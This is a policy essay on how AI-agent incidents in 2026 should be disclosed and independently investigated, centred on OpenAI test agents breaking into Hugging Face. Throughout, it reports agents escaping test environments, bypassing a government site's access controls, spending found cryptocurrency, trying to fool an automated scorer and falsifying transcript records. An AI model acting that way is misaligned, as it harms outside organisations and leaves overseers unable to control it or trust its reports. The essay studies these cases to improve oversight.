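Hugging Face published much more, and much sooner. It released a detailed technical timeline on 27 July, two weeks after it cut off the agents. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes its reason for publishing, "because the technique matters more than the incident". The timeline gave outsiders a sequence of actions they could classify, criticise and compare with their own logs.

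Hugging Face had an easier decision than Anthropic. The systems and the flaws in them were mostly its own, it had already repaired them, and by 27 July it was public knowledge that the attacker was a runaway test. Anthropic held confidential information about some 30 other organisations and was dealing with a state that could react to whatever it published. Those circumstances justify withholding some indicators and all the victims' names, but not the method behind the 80 to 90 percent figure, which would not have helped the attackers.

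OpenAI has taken a third approach, publishing a series of short case reports under pressure. In September, independent researchers documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. Reuters reported that the company had known for weeks. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". It also promised a framework for deciding what to disclose. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the case did not fit neatly into the categories of the EU Code of Practice.

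OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports. Fried and Sabin (2026) say in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the framework includes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. By 16 October the series had grown to 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The cases dated from January to 6 October, but most were from May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them only months later.

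The reports contain facts that no victim could have supplied. In one case, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In its written reasoning, it questioned several times whether this was ethical, then continued. The automated grader scoring the task did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong, a kind of cause other developers can look for. In another case, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet, paid for something with it and reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.

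OpenAI did not name the government website. Leaving out the name is acceptable in a public report if the agency has been told privately, though readers then cannot ask the agency for its version. Published reasoning may also become less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's tests of its newer model, Astra, the written reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

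The 19 cases can't be used as a count or rate of AI-driven incidents, because OpenAI selected them and some are not intrusions at all, such as a grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports on 6 October. The low number of recent cases may only mean that OpenAI has not found others yet. The company says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, but readers would need complete figures from before and after the change to see whether it worked. Being "similar to the ones we'd shared" is therefore a poor reason to leave a case out. A tenth similar case doesn't need a long report, but it should have a line in a table because the repetition is informative.

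Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing US transparency laws would not cover these events. OpenAI's series supports both points, because it is more informative than anything the law required and OpenAI can stop it at any time.

### Two rules that already strike a balance

Companies listed on US stock exchanges already have to publicly disclose some cybersecurity incidents. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in July 2023, a company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company has to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. For example, a company that judged an incident material on Monday 13 July 2026 would have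 had to file by Friday 17 July.

The filing covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. If required information is missing, the company says so in the filing and amends it within four business days of getting the information. The rule sensibly lets the public learn early that an incident happened and what its scope was, and leaves flaws and indicators to other channels.

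The US Attorney General can delay the filing by up to 30 days if they find that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. They can extend the delay by another 30 days and, in extraordinary national security cases, by a final 60, for a total of 120 days. A company cannot delay the filing on its own authority. The best-known delay is AT&T's. The company learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved a delay in May and another in June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it.

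Item 1.05 does not require a company to say anything about AI. It covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information, so a listed developer whose agent hacked someone else might have nothing to file under this item. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both privately held when Goryachev wrote in August, so neither had to file about the July incident.

California's SB 53 takes almost the opposite approach. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. This approach protects developers well, and the reports could eventually show trends, but they will not help anyone defend a network because an incident from January might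 not appear for a year.

The first summary may also be nearly empty, because the law's definition is so narrow. Readers could wrongly conclude that few incidents occurred. The office could prevent this by stating how many reports it received, how many it judged to be outside the definition and, in general terms, why. Because there are so few frontier developers, it would need to word even these descriptions carefully to keep the companies anonymous.

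### A staged schedule

Neither rule covers AI involvement, indicators or transcripts. The schedule below proposes who should be told each kind of fact, and when, after an incident in which an agent gained unauthorised access. The deadline of four working days comes from Item 1.05, but here it runs from when the company confirms the intrusion, so that nobody can delay disclosure by debating whether the intrusion was material.

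| Kind of fact | Who gets it first | When the public gets it | What justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Affected organisations, within about a day; authorities, by their deadlines | Within four working days of confirmation | A written request from police or a security agency, with an end date |
| Scope | Affected organisations, as facts emerge | In the first statement, marked as provisional | Victims' names stay out unless they agree |
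| AI involvement and confidence | Authorities and likely AI developers, once suspected | In the first statement, as "unknown", "possible", "suspected" or "confirmed" | Nothing, since "unknown" is an allowed answer |
| Indicators | Other defenders, in confidence, within hours | Within two weeks of the first statement | Investigators are still watching the servers, or an address belongs to an innocent party |
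| Flaw details | The software's maker, at once | A warning with the fix; full details about 30 days later | No fix exists, though a workaround should come out early if attackers are already using the flaw |
| Transcripts | Investigators, and affected organisations for the parts about them | Redacted extracts within 60 days of the first statement | Passwords, personal data and prompts that defeat safeguards stay out |

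The 30-day wait before publishing flaw details matches what happened in July. OpenAI published its technical account of how agents had escaped through JFrog's software 30 days after JFrog released its fixes. Customers who run their own copies of the software need some of that time to upgrade.

Companies should mark the scope as provisional because first statements often understate it. Within ten days of OpenAI's first acknowledgement of the Hugging Face intrusion, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) stated that more outside organisations had been affected than the company first reported. The wording "at least one organisation, as of 21 July" would have remained accurate as the count rose.

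A small company with no affected customers might reasonably leave publication to the AI developer, which can describe the victim without naming it. If both plan to publish, they should exchange drafts, but neither should be able to block the other from publishing.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported is a hard test case because a state was behind it and the victims had much to lose. Anthropic said only that it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. If it did so on 15 September and the ten-day investigation ended on 25 September, the first public statement would have been due on 1 October.

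| Kind of fact | What Anthropic did | What the schedule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Published on 13 November | Publish by 1 October |
| Scope | About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins, with sectors but no names | The same, marked as provisional |
| AI involvement | 80 to 90 percent of tactical work | "Confirmed", with a list of the decisions people made |
| Indicators | Shared privately | Private sharing at once; publication by 15 October |
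| Flaw details | The attackers' trick of posing as security testers, in outline | The same |
| Transcripts | None | Redacted extracts and counts of human messages by 30 November |

The schedule would have brought the announcement forward by 43 days. It starts after the ten-day investigation, when Anthropic had mapped the campaign and banned the accounts it had identified. The group already knew by then that someone had noticed it, which limits what an announcement would have given away. Publishing indicators by 15 October is harder to defend. A security agency might have wanted to keep watching the group's servers, and the schedule would have let the agency ask for a delay. Anthropic could then have said in November that it was withholding indicators at an authority's request, which would have been a better answer to Beaumont than saying nothing.

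The schedule does not require a company to name the state it suspects. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic's evidence included overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, activity during office hours and a pause during a Chinese holiday, and that the company could not reveal all of it. Most defenders can protect themselves without knowing which state is suspected, so a company can wait to name it until the evidence is ready to publish.

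### Overclaiming and underclaiming autonomy

A company can mislead the public by overstating or understating the AI's autonomy, and its motives depend on its role. An AI developer reporting malicious use may gain from a dramatic account, because it makes the model look powerful and puts the blame on a customer. An affected organisation may prefer to blame an unprecedented AI attack than to admit it forgot to patch a server. Security vendors may use a dramatic account to sell products. Even the attacker might benefit from one. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the espionage group had chosen a closely monitored American model because it wanted to be seen. This is speculation, but it is a reason to describe such groups' abilities soberly.

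When a report overclaims, executives may believe that an attack was almost fully autonomous and buy new AI defences when replacing old passwords would have done more good. Overclaiming also persists. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work" in a theft of login tokens from more than 40 companies, again without showing how it measured this.

Developers are more tempted to underclaim after an unintended intrusion, when they may be to blame. A company can describe a break-in as a vulnerability it discovered, or decide that a case is too similar to earlier ones to mention. It can also play down its own part by overstating the agent's independence. "The agent did it on its own" may be true of the individual steps but leave out who set the task, removed the safeguards and kept the test running after an alert.

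A record of each decision helps counter both, as long as it includes the decisions not to stop the agent. The company should state the unit and method for every percentage it publishes. It should use the same format for flattering and embarrassing cases, and leave corrections visible.

Underclaiming is harder to catch than overclaiming. Experts criticized Anthropic's bold claims within days because everyone could read them. The wiki case came to light only because the agents edited public pages, where researchers could count the edits. An agent that enters a private server leaves no public trail, and if the server's owner doesn't notice, only the agent's developer can reveal the intrusion.

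## Independent investigation of AI-driven incidents

Even when a developer discloses an intrusion by its agents, outsiders must take most of its account on trust, because the developer holds the evidence and has reasons to present it favourably. After the July intrusion, OpenAI withdrew the main model involved even from its own researchers, who then could not rerun it to test an explanation.

A company's account of an incident can mislead even if the company isn't lying. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how Chinese hackers had obtained a key that let them read US officials' email. Its staff had never found the file that the explanation depended on. Microsoft corrected the post only in March 2024, after a federal review board had repeatedly asked about it. Ordinary readers could not have caught the error because they had no way to ask for the file.

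### Six days at OpenAI

Three people carried out the most detailed outside investigation of an AI-driven incident so far. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they examined the Hugging Face intrusion from inside OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

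On 29 July 2026, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

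The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI's own investigation. The inquiry therefore did not cover how OpenAI handled its three alerts, the point security practitioners criticised most.

OpenAI initially allowed the investigators two days on site and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August, and gave them a larger set chosen with a broader search. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, many of them fragments of files. They had also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

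The extra visits changed the findings. Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought a name recurring in the messages referred to a phase of the agents' project. It usually referred to a single agent, which had assigned work to hundreds of others. A report written after the planned two days would have misdescribed one of the main coordinators.

The investigators tested whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95 percent of the message-board activity. The check was sensible, but a sample of 100 cannot rule out a small missing group. Even if they had traced all 100 messages, as many as 3 percent of the roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, or about 1,900, could plausibly have come from agents outside the set.

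OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators could describe their terms of access and state whether the redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They reported that nothing important was missing, except where they noted it in the text. Their private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

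The investigators needed those models because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, read the material and select passages for them to check. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* quotes Greenblatt's half-joking name for the exercise, a "slop-vestigation". Cotra told Axios that the team did not believe Sol had deceived them but could not confirm this.

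The investigators could not have read everything by hand in six days, but a second model would have helped. To keep the transcripts in the building, they could have run another company's open-weight model on OpenAI's premises. They could then have given it a sample of the same transcripts and compared its answers with the first model's.

### What the inquiry added

Several of the findings would change an incident report. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas earlier accounts described an attempt to steal test answers. Many agents had impossible tasks, because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs could not be exploited in the intended way.

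The inquiry also found that OpenAI's internal research model accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack and Sol for about 5 percent. OpenAI had named both models in July, but it listed Sol first and gave no proportions. A regulator deciding whether a product on the market had caused the intrusion would want those figures.

About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands or their results. The falsifications the investigation found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI said it saw no tampering with its monitors' logs. This may still be true, because the monitors could have read different logs, but checking the claim was outside the investigation's scope.

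### Were the terms too narrow?

Some readers argued that the report was too limited to count as independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could redact the text, and could decline to invite the same people next time. The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack and depended on a participant in that attack to read the evidence. They also could not ask whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern, although agents had been misusing OpenAI's systems since May.

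Wijk and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, but reply that OpenAI answered questions openly, supplied more data when asked and set a good precedent by bringing outsiders in early. They also disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

The critics are right about the scope, because investigators who cannot examine the missed warnings cannot establish whether the company could have prevented the intrusion. But calling the report a public relations exercise goes too far, since it contains findings that OpenAI had little reason to want published, such as the falsified transcripts. Dependence on the company's goodwill is a more lasting problem. Even an honest investigator has a reason to be gentle with a company whose permission they need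 for the next inquiry.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had asked for much more in late July, shortly before the inquiry began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted AI companies to systematically record cases in which agents clearly violated their developers' or users' intentions. The companies would then investigate the worst cases down to the training that produced the behaviour, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it in depth.

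*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reporting systems in safety-critical fields, including aviation, healthcare and industry, already collect both accidents and near misses, which analysts can study individually or in aggregate. An investigator who sees only the most dramatic case may mistake one of its unusual features for the cause.

METR already had some material for such a record. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, while others faked results or tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed internal models and non-public information, and each company approved what METR could disclose. The 44 incidents are therefore neither a complete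 count nor a list of break-ins at other organisations.

The table compares the access METR wants for a full investigation with what the July inquiry had.

| METR's proposal | The July inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could use Sol, but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
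| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| Retrain models without some of the data to see what changes (ablation tests) | Outside the scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes address the cause | Outside the scope |

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner. The July inquiry was narrow by this standard. Cost is another reason to reserve full investigations for the worst cases. Examining all 44 incidents at $400,000 each in computing would cost $17.6 million, excluding investigators' pay, though most would need far less analysis than a campaign by 700 agents.

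Voluntary investigation also puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage. When a developer invites outside investigators in, they publish a detailed account of its failures, while a competitor with a similar incident can stay silent. Cotra told Axios that the industry needs rules "enforced uniformly and fairly".

### Accident boards and the Cyber Safety Review Board

Transport investigators can investigate accidents without being invited. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter an accident site, seize or test wreckage, and subpoena records and witnesses. It is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, and its purpose is to find causes and recommend improvements, not to punish. Courts cannot admit its conclusions about the cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but they can admit much of the factual material.

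The board still relies on the companies involved for expertise. Engineers from an aircraft's manufacturer can join an investigation as members of a "party", but the board controls the investigation and excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers. In June 2024, after Boeing gave journalists non-public details about a panel that had blown off one of its aircraft, the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and subpoenaed the company to appear at a hearing. By contrast, when investigators examined OpenAI in its offices, the company controlled what they could publish.

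Cockpit recordings offer a precedent for handling agent transcripts. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board listen to the whole recording, but US law forbids the board to release the audio, so it publishes a written transcript of the parts relevant to the accident. A board investigating AI incidents could read every agent transcript, including passages that reveal how a company trains its models, and decide for itself which extracts the public needs.

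The comparison with aviation has limits, because wreckage remains after a crash, whereas a company can delete or retrain an AI model the next day. An AI board would need the power to order a developer to preserve the weights, the test environment and the logs, and to let investigators rerun the model in isolation. It would also need staff who can analyse AI models, and the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

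The US has tried a review board for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden ordered created in 2021. It began work in February 2022 with members from government and private companies. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies' cooperation. Its April 2024 report on the theft of officials' email called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and criticised the company for being slow to correct its blog post about the theft. A board without subpoena power can evidently still publish harsh findings if the company cooperates.

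In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone networks. An executive order had created the board, so Congress did not have to repeal a law. A board for AI incidents would need its own statute, fixed terms for members and a budget that does not depend on the companies it investigates.

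### Embedded assessors and the White House accord

In late 2026 the two companies instead gave evaluators desks in their offices before the next incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. An evaluator already on site could also save evidence on the day of an alert.

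Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

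METR had wide access, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it contained information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Earlier terms had been formally stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. They had worked only from the company's internal risk report. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of independence, because a company has less to redact when investigators see less confidential information.

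OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own training or controls. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

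Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

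OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. The restriction is still serious for an incident investigation, because an engineer who thinks a manager ignored an alert would have to say so with the company's knowledge.

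Both programmes also relate to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's promise. If so, a company can keep its pledge without letting anyone investigate a particular intrusion.

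Audits also need a standard to check against. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an auditor could verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish evidence instead of asking people to trust expert judgement. Incidents are easier to audit in one respect, because whether an agent entered a server on a given day is a factual question that investigators can answer from logs.

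### Congress and the courts

Government bodies can demand answers that a company would not volunteer. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions in September and requested, by 1 October, records of its policies and its handling of rogue AI activity. Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected problems, a decision that the METR and Redwood inquiry could not examine.

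A company does not have to answer a senator's letter, though a committee can follow it with a subpoena. Congress can also publish what it receives without the company's consent. But politicians choose the questions, and few of them can check a technical answer. Officials at the EU AI Office can also get the same records through requests for information, but the public may not see them.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. If the case proceeds, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, including about the alerts. But courts often keep such evidence confidential until a party uses it in a hearing, and a settlement could end the case before then. OpenAI's lawyers will also advise staff to volunteer as little as possible, which is reasonable in a lawsuit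 but makes it harder for engineers elsewhere to avoid the same mistake.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Access | Power to compel | Control over publication | Speed | Protection for witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport accident board | Site, recordings, records and staff | Yes | The board | First facts in about a month; final report usually in one to two years | Courts cannot use its conclusions about the cause in damages suits |
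| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025 | What companies volunteered | None | The government | About five to eight months per report | No special protection |
| METR and Redwood inquiry | Transcripts and nine researchers, but not the main model | None | OpenAI could redact | 28 days from agreement to report | No special protection |
| Embedded assessors, including those offered under the accord | Broad for METR at Anthropic; narrower at OpenAI | None beyond the contract | The companies can redact | Weeks, since the team is already on site | No special protection |
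| Congressional inquiry | What the company hands over or a committee subpoenas | Yes, by subpoena | Congress | Three weeks for Hawley's deadline; longer if the company resists | Possible immunity for compelled testimony |
| State lawsuit | Documents and testimony relevant to the claims | Yes, through the court | The judge and the parties | Often years | A lawyer and the right against self-incrimination |

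No existing way of investigating AI incidents is both fast and able to compel evidence. A practical arrangement would use embedded assessors for the first month and a board with legal powers for the worst cases. The assessors would make sure the company saved the model and its logs, then publish the basic facts. The board could take over when an agent had entered another organisation's systems and the harm was serious, or when the developer had ignored warnings. The board should also collect evidence from the affected organisation. METR and Redwood could not establish the full damage at Hugging Face because both main datasets in their inquiry came from OpenAI.

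An independent investigation board would be slow to set up and might make companies more defensive. Barring the use of its conclusions in damages suits, as aviation law does, would reduce that defensiveness, and victims could still rely on the original logs.

The board would also have to protect the people who talk to it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of leaving oversight to the companies. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. Another California law protects employees who report suspected crimes to the government. Neither law clearly covers an engineer who tells a private evaluator such as METR about a missed alert. A law creating the board should therefore extend protection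 from retaliation to anyone who answers questions from its investigators or from the assessors already on site.
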